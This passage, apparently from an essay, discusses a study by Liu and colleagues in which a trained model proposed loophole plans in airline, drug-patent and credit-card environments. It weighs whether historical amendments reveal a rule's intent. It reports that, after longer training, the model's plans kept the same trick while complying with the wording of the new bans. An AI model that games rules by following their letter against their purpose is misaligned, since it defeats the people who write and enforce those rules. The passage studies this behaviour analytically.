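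It is harder to tell what a match shows about intentions. One environment concerns airline tickets. A flight to a distant city with a stopover can cost less than a flight to the stopover city, so some travelers buy the longer trip and get off at the stopover. Airlines have rules against this. One of the trained model's plans included this trick and several others, and it matched nine of the ten amendments for that environment.

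But the task in that environment was to reach the destination as cheaply as possible, and the plan did that. It counts as an exploit only if we judge it by the airline's intention rather than the traveler's. The amendments confirm what the airline wanted, which was already clear.

American drug-patent law is a more promising case because its rules are supposed to serve the public. Under the Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, makers of brand-name drugs could obtain several 30-month delays to the approval of a cheaper generic version. In 2003, Congress limited them to one delay per application. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applies to settlements in which a brand-name maker pays a generic competitor to stay off the market, but it did not ban such settlements. Bills against "product hopping," in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug before generic competition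 arrives, had not passed as of 2026. The bans that emerged during training followed roughly the same order and then covered product hopping as well.

The 2003 amendment is fairly good evidence that repeated delays were never the purpose of the law. It isn't conclusive, because a different Congress passed the amendment and may have wanted something different. Institutions also change rules for reasons unrelated to the rules' original purpose. For example, a sports league may ban a tactic because it is dull to watch, without thinking the teams that used it had cheated.

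The absence of a patch is much weaker evidence, because a practice can be a loophole before any amendment closes it. Passing a bill against product hopping would not turn it from a legitimate practice into an exploit, since the companies would have been doing the same thing beforehand. Bills also fail for reasons such as lobbying and lack of time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the historical patches cover only the loopholes that regulators noticed. After they removed near-duplicates, 12.8 percent of the trained model's plans matched no amendment. Some of these plans may be undiscovered loopholes, and others may be legitimate or unworkable.

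A patch can also fail to block the exploit it was written for. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans used the same underlying trick while complying with the wording of the accumulated bans. A tester relying on stability would have judged these plans sound because they survived the patch. Language models wrote the bans during training, so the results are weak evidence of how well legislators would have done, though people also work around the wording of tax law.

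A later patch therefore shows that someone who could change the rule objected to a strategy. How much it shows about the original intention depends on who made the patch and why. When benchmark maintainers delete a leaked solution, the patch is unusually good evidence of that intention, because they are responsible for the task and can explain what it was meant to measure.
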